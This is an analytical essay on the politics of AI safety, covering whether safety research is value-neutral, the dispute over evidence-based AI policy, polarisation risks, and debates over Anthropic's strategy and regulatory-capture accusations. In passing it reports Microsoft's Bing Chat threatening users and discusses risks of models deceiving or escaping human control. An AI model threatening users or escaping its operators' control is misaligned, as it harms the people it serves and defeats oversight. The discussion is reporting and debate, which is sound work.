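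An AI model can do harm even when it works perfectly. If a government uses AI to track its critics, better alignment makes the system more reliable, which puts the critics in more danger. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) makes the general argument that the greatest risks from technology have come from the people who control it. This is a problem for the claim that safeguards serve everyone equally. A method that stops a model from escaping its operators' control protects everyone from that accident, but it also gives the operators a more dependable tool.

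Later work holds that a technical agenda which ignores power strengthens those who already have it. *Be Aware the Perils of Solutionism in AI Safety* (Pi, 2025) describes how this could happen. Companies building advanced AI fund or hire safety researchers, who then study how to release such systems safely and stop asking whether anyone should build them. Their work makes the companies look responsible, which helps them influence the rules. Pi's commentary illustrates this process but does not measure it, and there are counterexamples. The scientists in the IDAIS dialogues, for instance, have proposed ruling out some kinds of system altogether.

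In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences, and found that the share about safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Part of this difference comes from the method, because each paper could belong to only one field and the definitions placed discrimination under ethics, so a paper about discrimination was unlikely to count as a safety paper.

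Silva and Oduro's finding that 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics is more informative. Researchers who score a model's answers by computer can find harms that show up in the answers, but they will tend to miss harms that arise when an employer or a police force uses the model. Silva and Oduro also point to the safety frameworks in which frontier companies say what would make them hold a model back. The companies write these themselves, and nearly all concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The exceptions, NVIDIA and Cohere, also cover discrimination.

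The usual reply is that if "safety" covered every social question, nobody could show that a model was safe. Testers can find out whether a model helps a novice make a nerve agent, but there is no agreed test for whether it is good for democracy. In *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, Albergotti (2024) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of extinction from AI, as saying that it is "usually wiser to think about different problems differently". Albergotti adds that no single agency could deal with every effect of AI, and that grouping bioweapons with disputes over diversity would expose both to "toxic political discourse".

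In the same article, Nelson answers that the term was broad to begin with and that the UK government narrowed it in 2023. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights supports her account of the history, though she led the work on it. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* notes that the Blueprint's section on safe systems covers discrimination and bias. But other people had already used "AI safety" in the narrower sense for years, so the history does not settle who is right.

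In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) ask which definition of AI safety would be most useful, leaving the field's history aside. They would count any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI as AI safety, and would judge each project on its merits. They argue that the definition matters because it affects which researchers governments listen to as experts.

A field this broad would not need a single test. Medicine includes both broken bones and depression, and doctors diagnose them in different ways. Narrow topics are also not always easier to test. Researchers have shown that an algorithm used in American health care referred too few Black patients for extra help, but nobody can yet run a decisive test for whether a future system would escape control. The objection is a good argument against a single verdict of "safe" that covers every harm, and against giving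 one agency all the work, but it is a poor reason to leave power out of the research. Lazar wants to keep the technical side too. According to Stanford Ethics in Society, he told a workshop there that the best hope was to combine deep technical work with an equally strong understanding of incentives and power.

### The dispute over "evidence-based" policy

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most capable models, saying that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, most of them well-known academics, made the case more carefully that year. It argued that the risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell,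 2025) replied that too high a standard can prevent the evidence from ever appearing.

The threshold calculation supports Bommasani and colleagues up to a point. If a precaution costs 500 instead of 10, it is worth taking only when the probability of the harm exceeds 50%, so a drastic measure needs much stronger evidence than a modest one. They also asked for research on marginal risk, the danger AI adds to what people can already do with a search engine or a textbook. The calculation should use marginal risk because a rule on AI cannot prevent harm that would happen anyway. Their position is not just an industry one, since Nelson was a co-author, as was Arvind Narayanan, who had written with Lazar about the people who control technology.

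Narayanan goes further in *AI Snake Oil*, a book he wrote with Sayash Kapoor. They argue that estimates of the probability of disaster from future, human-level AI are meaningless because there are no past cases to calibrate them against. If they are right, the thresholds of 1% and 20% are little help with that risk, because nobody can tell whether its probability is above or below them. But then nobody can show that waiting is safe either, and governments still have to choose a policy.

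Casper and colleagues agree that evidence is indispensable, but they argue that the evidence available to governments is biased, partly because companies choose what to disclose. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had gone wrong, though one would have been useful to other researchers. Companies also have a legal reason not to record dangers. One guide for businesses warns that an engineer's email to a supervisor about a possible fault may become evidence in a future lawsuit.

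The evidence is also better for harms that are easy to measure. Developers can readily train a model not to insult an ethnic group, but the model may still associate that group with worse jobs or traits, which is harder to detect and correct. There may be no evidence about an unprecedented disaster until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart during its tenth launch, and engineers had discounted the warnings partly because of those successes.

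Casper and colleagues then discuss the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which used calls for more research to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". Casper and colleagues print his words, unlabelled, beside a 1990 argument against climate action and a 2024 letter against SB 1047, and ask readers to guess which is which. The striking similarity proves little, because someone who sincerely thought the evidence was weak would say much the same. The evidence that smoking causes cancer was also already strong by 1965, much stronger than the evidence in 2024 that AI could cause a catastrophe.

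The more useful parallel is that the regulated companies held much of the information. Casper and colleagues also report that five of the *Path* article's seventeen authors had ties to for-profit companies that the article did not list. The authors later added a note that such ties existed but did not specify them. They should have told readers about the ties, though the omission does not make their argument wrong.

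*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* distinguishes between two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with a system, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules govern how developers work, like a requirement for nutrition labels. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to delay a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

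The paper lists 15 such measures. For example, developers would register their most advanced models with the government, have outsiders assess the risks, report serious incidents and keep documents that a court could compare with competitors' documents. Whistleblowers would have legal protection. By the paper's count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 measures as of February 2025. The United States and the United Kingdom had each adopted one, a government institute for studying AI.

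These measures are less burdensome than a ban. If a reporting rule imposed a burden of 1 unit and could help avert a harm of 1,000 units, it would be worth having if it had more than a 0.1% chance of making the difference. Companies may object that the information could lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. Process rules also involve value judgments, since someone must define a "serious incident". If the definition covered only cyberattacks and weapons, the reports would provide no evidence about discrimination.

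The two camps agree on more than their titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues also called for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, and said policymakers should look into transparency requirements. They did not say what part regulators should play in most of this, while Casper and colleagues want the law to require it. Casper and colleagues have the better argument here, because a company that keeps quiet about its failures is unlikely to start reporting them voluntarily. But they do not show how much evidence would justify a ban or a long delay, and a high standard still makes sense for those measures.

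### Which separations survive

These arguments rule out the strictest separation between findings and values, because calling a model "safe" always depends on a judgment about which harms matter and how much risk is acceptable. A report can still leave policy recommendations to others, as the *International AI Safety Report* does, if it states its standards and shows what would change under different ones. The arguments also strengthen the case for keeping company money out of safety research, since a company bears only part of the harm and may therefore accept more risk. But independence from companies does not make researchers neutral, because governments and philanthropists also choose which risks to fund research on.

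This argument leaves the case for separation from political parties largely unaffected. Researchers can make value judgments without joining a party, though they cannot claim that their work is free of politics in every sense. The argument somewhat strengthens the case for separation from national rivalry. If one country would pay the whole cost of the precaution but suffer only a fifth of the harm, a government that counted only its own citizens would wait until the probability of harm reached 5%, while one that counted everyone would act at 1%.

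## The case for taking part only in the politics that safety requires

Someone can accept that safety research involves value judgments and still want researchers to stay out of most political fights. On this middle view, a movement that asks governments to license AI models or sign treaties is already in politics, so it should pursue those policies openly and avoid other political causes. The 2026 essay *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* argues for this with the example of an astronomer who discovers an asteroid that has a 50% chance of hitting Earth in 2035. She goes on television, testifies before Congress and founds an institute to deflect it. She also posts constantly about zoning reform. She may be right about zoning, but people will wonder why she spends time on it if the asteroid is real, and some will start to treat the asteroid as one more political cause.

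### Three rules for a single cause

The essay calls the politics that the movement cannot do without "load-bearing". This includes rules on computing power, licensing, export limits, liability for companies and treaties. Everything else is "hobby politics", such as opinions on immigration, feminism or the Middle East. The essay's author does not dismiss these subjects. The worry is that each opinion puts off people who disagree with it, and that the whole movement pays, because someone who dislikes one prominent researcher's view of immigration may trust other researchers less. The essay assumes this cost without measuring it, though experiments on advocacy and credibility could test it. It proposes three rules:

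1. Safety organisations should be formally non-partisan. They should endorse no candidates, except perhaps over AI safety itself, and take no position on other issues.
2. The more public a person's role in AI safety, the more that person should keep other causes private.
3. The movement should deliberately seek champions on both the left and the right, because an appeal to universal values will not win them by itself.

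The exception in the first rule is awkward because a candidate who supports a testing law also has positions on tax and abortion, and an endorsement helps advance those too. Groups that spend money on elections can reduce this problem, but not eliminate it, by backing candidates in both parties.

The line between the two kinds of politics is also easier to draw for zoning than for jobs. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages on 1,063 people, in which warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Warnings about human extinction had the least potential in every demographic group. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that a broader base may be the only way for the field to get what it wants. A campaigner who agrees could argue that unemployment is load-bearing because only a large public movement will win a treaty.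 The essay's definition seems to allow this, since it covers whatever the movement's central aims require, but then the rules exclude much less than the zoning example suggests.

The third rule is to give each side a reason to care that fits what it already believes, and doing so can look insincere. In his newsletter *Threading the Needle*, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, warns that transparent opportunism can hurt AI policy with both parties. *The current AI strategic landscape*, written by a supporter who has "zero interest in pretending to be conservative", suggests that people on each side should campaign as themselves and not try to coordinate. This would be more honest, but it would break the second rule, because people who campaign as leftists or conservatives will usually also talk about other issues their side cares about.

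### Quiet policymaking and bursts of attention

Some people who want to keep AI safety out of party conflict also want to keep it out of the headlines. They can draw on punctuated equilibrium, a model the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed to explain why policy stays much the same for years and then changes suddenly. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) starts from the fact that governments, like people, can give their full attention to only a few things at a time. Governments therefore leave most issues to small communities of specialists, such as agencies, congressional committees and interest groups, which work in parallel, out of public view, and mostly make small adjustments.

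Sometimes a single interest dominates such a community and holds a "policy monopoly", in the model's terms. A simple, attractive picture of the issue, part fact and part emotion, helps to protect the monopoly. American nuclear power had such a monopoly for years, while people associated nuclear power with economic progress and technical expertise. Baumgartner and Jones (1991), in *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, recall that in 1955 Americans expected electricity "too cheap to meter". Two decades later, Americans thought nuclear power was dangerous, and the specialists had lost control of the issue.

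When people start to see an issue differently, newcomers take an interest, and the issue moves to Congress and the president. Attention then attracts more attention. In the late 1960s, press coverage, public concern and congressional hearings about crime all rose together. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Attention later faded, but institutions created during such periods tend to last.

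Gun control shows why people who want careful AI policy worry about the issue becoming partisan. In 1977, National Rifle Association members who wanted to fight gun laws took control of the organization from leaders more interested in hunting and conservation, and in the following years gun control became a matter of party identity. Many voters in both parties still agree on some measures, such as keeping guns from people under domestic violence restraining orders. If AI safety became partisan too, a few basic measures might still pass. That would reassure people who think those measures are enough, but not people who think survival requires a treaty.

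However, the model does not always support keeping an issue quiet. Baumgartner and colleagues write that major change requires access to the wider political agenda, though access does not guarantee it, and that outsiders often have to mobilise to overcome entrenched interests. If frontier companies are the dominant specialists, keeping AI safety quiet protects their monopoly. The model also concerns politicisation, in which an issue becomes an object of conflict, more than polarisation, in which opinions divide by party. An issue can become prominent without dividing the parties.

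The early history of American AI law gives some support to restraint. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed 129 state legislators and studied AI laws that three states passed between 2019 and 2022. They found broad support from both parties, which they attribute partly to how the laws' supporters framed the issue. In Idaho, for example, supporters wanted transparency about algorithms that estimate whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. They presented this as a question of good government rather than criminal justice reform, on which the parties already had fixed positions. A computer science professor testified, and the bail industry had reason to want the algorithms regulated because they threatened its business.

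Jacobson and colleagues also found that legislators of both parties could accept modest requirements such as transparency, but stronger rules were more likely to divide them. This is a problem for the second-cause essay, because licensing and limits on computing power are strong rules. A movement that never mentioned immigration could still polarise people by asking for these rules. Only about 2% of the legislators approached took part in the study, and the researchers chose laws that had passed, so they could not see bills that partisanship had blocked.

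### What happened to climate change

The second-cause essay relies heavily on the example of climate change, which became partisan despite its universal appeal. The essay gives three reasons. Industries that stood to lose from climate policy spent heavily to make it look like a left-wing cause. The proposed remedies, such as regulation and international agreements, resembled what the left already wanted. And climate activists spoke up on so many other issues that sceptical Republicans came to see climate policy as part of a package they disliked.

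Research on American opinion points to a further cause. In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) combined nearly 200 opinion polls with an automated analysis of news coverage to track climate scepticism from 1986 to 2014. Scepticism, including among Republicans, rose and fell with party cues (signals in the news about where politicians stood), especially those from Democrats. Because this pattern could have other causes, they also ran an experiment on party cues with 3,000 Americans. They conclude that Republicans were reacting against Democratic leaders as well as following their own.

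This evidence supports the essay's third rule better than its second. If Democrats' support for climate action helped to drive Republicans away, it could have done so even if activists had mentioned no other cause. Democrats in Congress seem to have argued much as a disciplined movement would want. *Time to Wake Up* (2021), an analysis of floor speeches from 1996 to 2015, found that Democrats stressed the weight of scientific evidence, while Republicans relied more on stories and anecdotes. The essay may still be right that activists' other causes did damage, but neither study tested that. The findings also suggest that recruiting a prominent Democrat to champion AI safety may put Republicans off unless a prominent Republican takes it up at about the same time.

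Other studies make party cues look less powerful. Skytte (2025), in *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues*, found that cues in real news stories barely changed most people's views on policy. Wang found, using data on American counties from 1990 to 2024, that social pressure shaped opinion on climate change much more than the news did. These results can fit with Merkley and Stecula's if cues add up over decades, or if they reach most people through friends and neighbours. *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023) reports an experiment on 24 policy issues in which Donald Trump's and Joe Biden's positions moved their own supporters, often more than arguments did, but did not make those supporters less open to the arguments.

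The American experience is also unusual. Hornsey, Harris and Fielding's *Relationships among conspiratorial beliefs, conservatism and climate scepticism across nations* found that the link between climate scepticism and ideology was stronger and more consistent in the United States than in any of the 24 other countries studied. The World Economic Forum (2017) attributes the difference partly to America's two-party system and its influential conservative think tanks. *Validating the Climate Policy Support Scale*, a study of 63 countries, found that conservatives were less likely than others to support climate policies in many countries, but more likely to in a substantial minority of them.

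Climate change also divides people outside the United States. Columbia Public Health's *Global Study Finds Trust of Climate Scientists Split Across Political Spectrum* describes a survey of 26 countries in which people on the right trusted climate scientists less, with the widest gaps in wealthy democracies and English-speaking countries. Pew Research Center's *Global climate change as a threat* (2025) found that majorities in 22 of 25 countries called climate change a major threat, though in many places people on the left were more likely to say so. The politics of climate change are therefore a poor guide to how AI safety will fare everywhere, but they are a reasonable warning for the United States, where many frontier AI companies are based.

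Even there, regulation and treaties do not always cause a partisan split. Hornsey and colleagues compare climate change with CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. People who disliked regulation or distrusted official science had similar grounds to object to both, and parts of the chemical industry did resist, but hardly any grassroots movement of ozone sceptics appeared. CFCs were much easier to replace than fossil fuels, and their damage was easier to demonstrate than a future catastrophe from AI. AI safety looks closer to climate change in both respects.

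### Can advocates prevent polarisation?

Some critics of restraint think AI safety will become partisan whatever advocates do. They argue that once voters care enough about an issue, two parties competing for those voters will take opposite sides. Leicht makes a related argument in *Seductive Salience*. He expects that when AI becomes a prominent political issue, debate will follow wider moods more than the merits of any policy. For instance, if unemployment rises for some other reason, people will blame AI. Researchers can do little to change that by staying quiet about unrelated issues such as zoning.

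Leicht advises deciding which policies need public attention. Large-scale redistribution to workers who lose their jobs probably cannot pass without it. Safety rules for the most capable models need precision, so he would have specialists negotiate them quietly and early. He considers the AI proposals from Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez badly designed, and criticises safety advocates for encouraging the two left-wing politicians to take up the issue. He thinks public anger is better at stopping policies than at designing them. A loose alliance, ranging from artists in Nashville to people warning of AI catastrophe on the right-wing programme *War Room*, helped defeat attempts at a moratorium on AI regulation, but its members agree on little about what the rules should be.

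One objection is that this keeps the public out of a decision that affects everyone. Leicht says this worries him too, but he thinks elected officials should get a chance to work out a policy that voters can then judge. Another objection is that companies have no reason to compromise in private. He answers that they should fear what an angry public would demand later. That threat is only convincing if somebody is making the public angry, so his quiet negotiators may depend on the campaigners he wants to restrain. There may also be little chance left for quiet negotiation. In 2026, ChinaTalk's *How AI becomes a political crisis* introduced an interview with Leicht by noting how much more prominent AI had become in six months, with protests against data centres across the country.

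AI can become a prominent political issue without polarising people, at least at first. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy were shown competing political accounts of the economic effects of AI and automation. The accounts shifted people's policy preferences in the expected directions but reduced their willingness to take political action and their support for the most extreme petitions. The experiment dealt with jobs, not catastrophe, and it could not reproduce years of party conflict. Still, it counts against the idea that any political framing of AI will immediately drive people apart, and against campaigners' hopes that such framing will bring people out to protest.

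Positions can also harden without political parties being involved. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Turning a Blind Eye* (2025) describes AI policy as split between "accelerationists" and "safetyists", each preoccupied with the other's moves, and argues that this makes compromise impossible. A safety organisation could follow all three rules and still contribute to this division.

### What silence and distance from the left might cost

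Other critics object to restraint on moral grounds. They argue that staying silent about an injustice is also a choice, and that it usually helps whoever benefits from the injustice. One commenter on the second-cause essay calls it "very wrong" to reject an alliance with the left over its focus on present harms while courting the right, which the commenter believes ignores all harms.

The essay's author could answer that working on one problem does not mean being indifferent to others. Nobody accuses a cancer charity of supporting homelessness because it has no housing policy, and the rules leave people free to vote, donate and volunteer as they like. This is a good answer for issues like zoning, but it is weaker when the other injustice involves AI, such as a government using a model to track its critics. A group that helps make such models more reliable, and says nothing about who uses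 them, bears more responsibility than the astronomer, who had no part in causing the asteroid threat.

The author replies on strategic grounds that many people on the left regard AI as a scam, which makes them odd partners for a movement convinced that AI will transform the world. Republicans also held power when the essay appeared, and some of them, including Josh Hawley and Ron DeSantis, were worried about AI. The commenter answers that the left is a "big tent" with room for people who fear extinction, and that more people on the left would share this fear if safety advocates joined. The author concedes that Sanders is one prominent person on the left who already does. Both descriptions of the left are partly right, which is a reason to look for allies on particular measures instead of choosing a side.

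The same commenter argues that people who worried about AI took alignment jobs at frontier companies because their distance from the left had kept them from learning its suspicion of the profit motive. The companies went on to race each other. In a left-wing coalition, the commenter says, those people would have opposed the companies from outside. The essay's author replies that most company staff are apolitical technologists who like interesting work. That may be true, but the complaint was about the minority who joined for safety reasons, and neither side offers evidence about why they joined. Distance from the left is at most part of the explanation, because many of them believed they could do more about the most dangerous systems by helping to build them.

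## The case for pursuing safety inside competing companies, and the charge of self-interest

Anthropic's founders acted on that belief. Dario Amodei, now its chief executive, left OpenAI with several colleagues, and they started the company in 2021. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei explains the idea that a company building AI carefully, publishing its safety methods and arguing for regulation could make the whole industry less dangerous than it would otherwise be. Some critics think Anthropic exaggerates the danger to win rules that hurt its competitors. Others think the danger is real and that Anthropic is making it worse.

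### The companies' case

The argument starts from the premise that somebody will build powerful AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei's earlier essay, argues that a careful developer who refuses to take part either deprives people of the benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian governments. Amodei also argues that the chance of disaster depends on how developers train their models, how well they can see what a model is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong, so he rejects the picture of AI as a gamble with fixed odds.

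He also thinks that safety researchers need very capable models to study. He saw little point in the pause that people called for in 2023, because the models of the time could not deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack. He writes that studying them to learn about the alignment of later systems was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are much more informative. This is a good reason to give safety researchers access to the best models, but it does not show that the researchers have to build them. Anthropic has promised to let outside evaluators work in the company with roughly an employee's access.

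A successful company can also set an example, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". Competitors can copy the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and if engineers prefer to work for a careful company, competitors have to become more careful if they want to hire them. Amodei asks new recruits who chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice once a few people have done so.

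Most of the evidence for this comes from Amodei himself. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz likes the recruiting method but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much the practice matters. After Anthropic made its promise about outside evaluators in September 2026, a White House accord recommended similar steps for the industry. This fits Amodei's account, though the accord may have had other causes.

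Finally, a company that sells AI can raise far more money than a charity can. Kahn's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's revenue had reached a yearly rate of $65 billion by August. Most of that is not spent on safety, but 2% of it would be more than Coefficient Giving, the field's largest philanthropic donor, expected to give in 2026. Commercial success also makes governments listen. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), by the pseudonymous CA23, is mostly critical of Anthropic, but lists influence on policy and probable improvements in competitors' safety practices among the points in the company's favour.

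OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, put more weight on competition itself. They write in *People must remain in control of the future* that it gives people choice and helps to prevent a concentration of power. That is a reason to have several frontier companies, but Amodei's argument works only if one of them is more careful than the rest and the others follow.

### Adding to the race

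Amodei concedes a "real tension" in his plan. A leading company has more influence on the others, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic has set off two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He considers even Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate", so he thinks persuading other companies to match them does little to make up for speeding those companies up.

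Whether Anthropic does more good than harm depends on how much its example leads competitors to adopt safeguards, and how much competition with it leads them to rush their testing. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe would be 10% without the company. If the added safeguards cut that chance by a fifth, it would fall to 8%. If rushed testing then raised it by half, to 12%, the world would have been better off without Anthropic. Nobody has measured either effect, and it's hard to see how anyone could, since there is no world without Anthropic to compare with ours.

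Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This helps his case because, if Anthropic closed tomorrow, its competitors would soon build whatever it was about to build. However, Anthropic's past competition may already have sped them up by much more than a few months. The closeness of the race also weakens his case, because a company with such a short lead cannot stop for long without losing it. CA23 believes Anthropic's real strategy is to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then use its lead for alignment research. On current trends, CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month.

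Another worry is that Anthropic makes building dangerous AI look respectable. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) reports a debate between two safety commentators, Liron Shapira and Rob Miles. Shapira agreed that Anthropic's staff are sincere, but said that if even they build AI, "that makes it okay for anybody to build AI". Miles thought the company was well placed to work on safety, but said it would be better if nobody were moving towards superintelligence.

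These objections reached a much larger audience in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon had spent three years working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In posts reproduced by Mok (2026) in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81* that the chief executives of frontier companies themselves called for a slowdown in the following days.

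Safety advocates then turned on Anthropic as it prepared to sell shares to the public. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced that the center, a non-profit, had signed a "MisAnthropic Statement" with prominent figures. According to the statement, Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, report that it soon had more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates. The share sale went ahead the next day and raised over $81 billion, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised Elon Musk's xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, though for a token salary. The number and variety of signatories make it unlikely that this tie explains the statement.

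Amodei answers that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Outsiders can't easily tell what would change the company's mind, and the people deciding would have a lot of money at stake. However, Anthropic's leaders have also asked for ways to slow everyone down. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Amodei, several of his co-founders and OpenAI's head of safety signed a letter calling for tools to "pace the frontier". Governments probably give such a letter more weight when the signatories build the systems themselves.

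### The accusation of regulatory capture

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about his fear of AI. "We are growing extremely powerful systems that we do not fully understand," he wrote. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, responded on X by accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and calling it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Regulatory capture happens when a company or industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests.

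*Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Hoffman, an investor, then called Anthropic "one of the good guys", while Elon Musk endorsed Sacks in one word. Amodei published a statement about "inaccurate claims" regarding the company's policies, in which he agreed with Vice President Vance that AI should bring as many benefits and as few harms as possible.

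The dispute resumed in August 2026. On a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, the technology investor Gavin Baker said that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Anthropic's head of communications called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks noted that Amodei had not denied it himself, and repeated his charge that Anthropic wanted strict rules that only it could easily follow.

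Amodei replied on X that whether regulation protects large companies or restrains them "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of". He said Anthropic tried to propose rules that would slow frontier companies down and give smaller competitors an advantage. Sacks answered that a federal agency would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices where people queue for driving licences. He argued that models would wait for approval while China's developers carried on. Sacks wrote that Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while he and his allies think it is "too powerful to centralize".

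Nearly everyone in this argument had a financial stake in it. Sacks co-founded Craft Ventures, which invests in start-ups, the kind of company he said the rules were hurting. Musk owns a competitor of Anthropic. Hoffman's firm, Greylock, had invested in Anthropic, as he acknowledged. Their interests are a reason to check their claims, but not to assume they are false.

Sincerity does not rule out self-interest either, because people who sincerely fear AI could still favour rules that happen to suit their employer. Albergotti, after years of covering companies, judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". Coxon, despite having just resigned in protest, wrote that people building AI really believe it could kill everyone and that this is "not a marketing stunt". These accounts count against Sacks's claim about fear-mongering, but it is more useful to look at the rules these people favour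 than at their sincerity.

### Testing the charge against a law

Rules can protect large companies because much of the cost of following them is fixed. A company has to hire lawyers, write reports and pay for audits whether it has a thousand customers or a billion. Suppose a law costs every AI company $2 million a year:

| Company's yearly revenue | Cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $5 million | 40% |
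| $50 million | 4% |
| $500 million | 0.4% |
| $65 billion (Anthropic's rate in August 2026) | 0.003% |

The cost of complying with the law might force the smallest companies to close or keep them from starting, while Anthropic could easily afford it. If enough small competitors disappeared, Anthropic could gain more from the law than it paid to comply.

The usual remedy is to exempt small companies. California's SB 53, a 2025 law requiring more openness about safety, is a good test because Anthropic was the only major AI company to back it, according to Nolan. The law applies only to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations, which costs many millions of dollars. Of those, only developers with revenue above $500 million a year face its heaviest duty, which is to publish and follow a detailed safety framework. In the example, therefore, only Anthropic, in the last row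 of the table, would pay the full $2 million.

SB 53 is therefore a poor example of capture. It puts most of its burden on Anthropic and its largest competitors, and a start-up that builds an app on someone else's model has no duties under it. Sacks could reply that he was objecting to the number of state laws. Each of fifty sets of rules would add a fixed cost, and if some had no exemptions for small companies, a small company with customers in every state would suffer most. That is a fair point against state legislation in general, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's favoured laws were designed to hurt start-ups.

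The stricter rules that Amodei proposed in November 2026 are harder to judge. He wants governments or licensed testers to examine frontier models, outside evaluators to work inside every frontier company, and the government to be able to block both releases and training. An exemption would still spare start-ups, but it would not help a company with one very capable model and a fraction of Anthropic's income. The rules might also be difficult for developers who let anyone download their models, because they cannot withdraw a model afterwards. Amodei says he wants to leave room for these "open-weights" models, but whether his proposals would do so depends on details he has not settled.

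Even a law that favours large companies may be worth having. Kahn compares AI with restaurants, where big chains probably find it easier to follow food safety rules than small ones do. Yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, and diners are better off with the rules. The comparison is generous to AI regulation, since opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model. But it shows that a law can cost small businesses more and still protect the public, so critics need to ask how much competition a rule removes as well as who supports it.

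### Promises under pressure

Other critics fear that companies will do too little once safety becomes expensive. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. It disbanded the team less than a year later. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He then joined Anthropic. Altman replied that OpenAI had more to do and was committed to doing it.

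In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety rules saying it might relax some requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Those conditions matter, but the clause still lets the least careful company affect what the others do. This would be a race to the bottom, which Amodei accepts commercial competition can cause.

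Anthropic also weakened its safety policy in February 2026. The original policy committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, and the new version dropped that unconditional commitment. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argued that stopping alone would help nobody if less careful companies carried on. He may be right, but Anthropic knew it had competitors when it made the promise. The episode is evidence that a company's voluntary commitments are least reliable when keeping them would hurt the company most.

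Its record on legislation is also mixed. In 2025 Anthropic fought an attempt to stop states from regulating AI. In October 2026, Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* discussed a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had written. It would have overridden so much state law that he was unsure whether it was better than no bill. A month later Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect AI companies from lawsuits. The draft may have been an attempt to compromise with a Congress that wanted a single national standard, but it would also have spared Anthropic some state rules.

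Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company and sometimes doesn't. For example, keeping Mythos off general sale probably cost Anthropic revenue. Cases like this are hard to reconcile with the view that safety is only a sales pitch, but they do not show that the company would accept a much larger loss.

### What a six-week delay costs and buys

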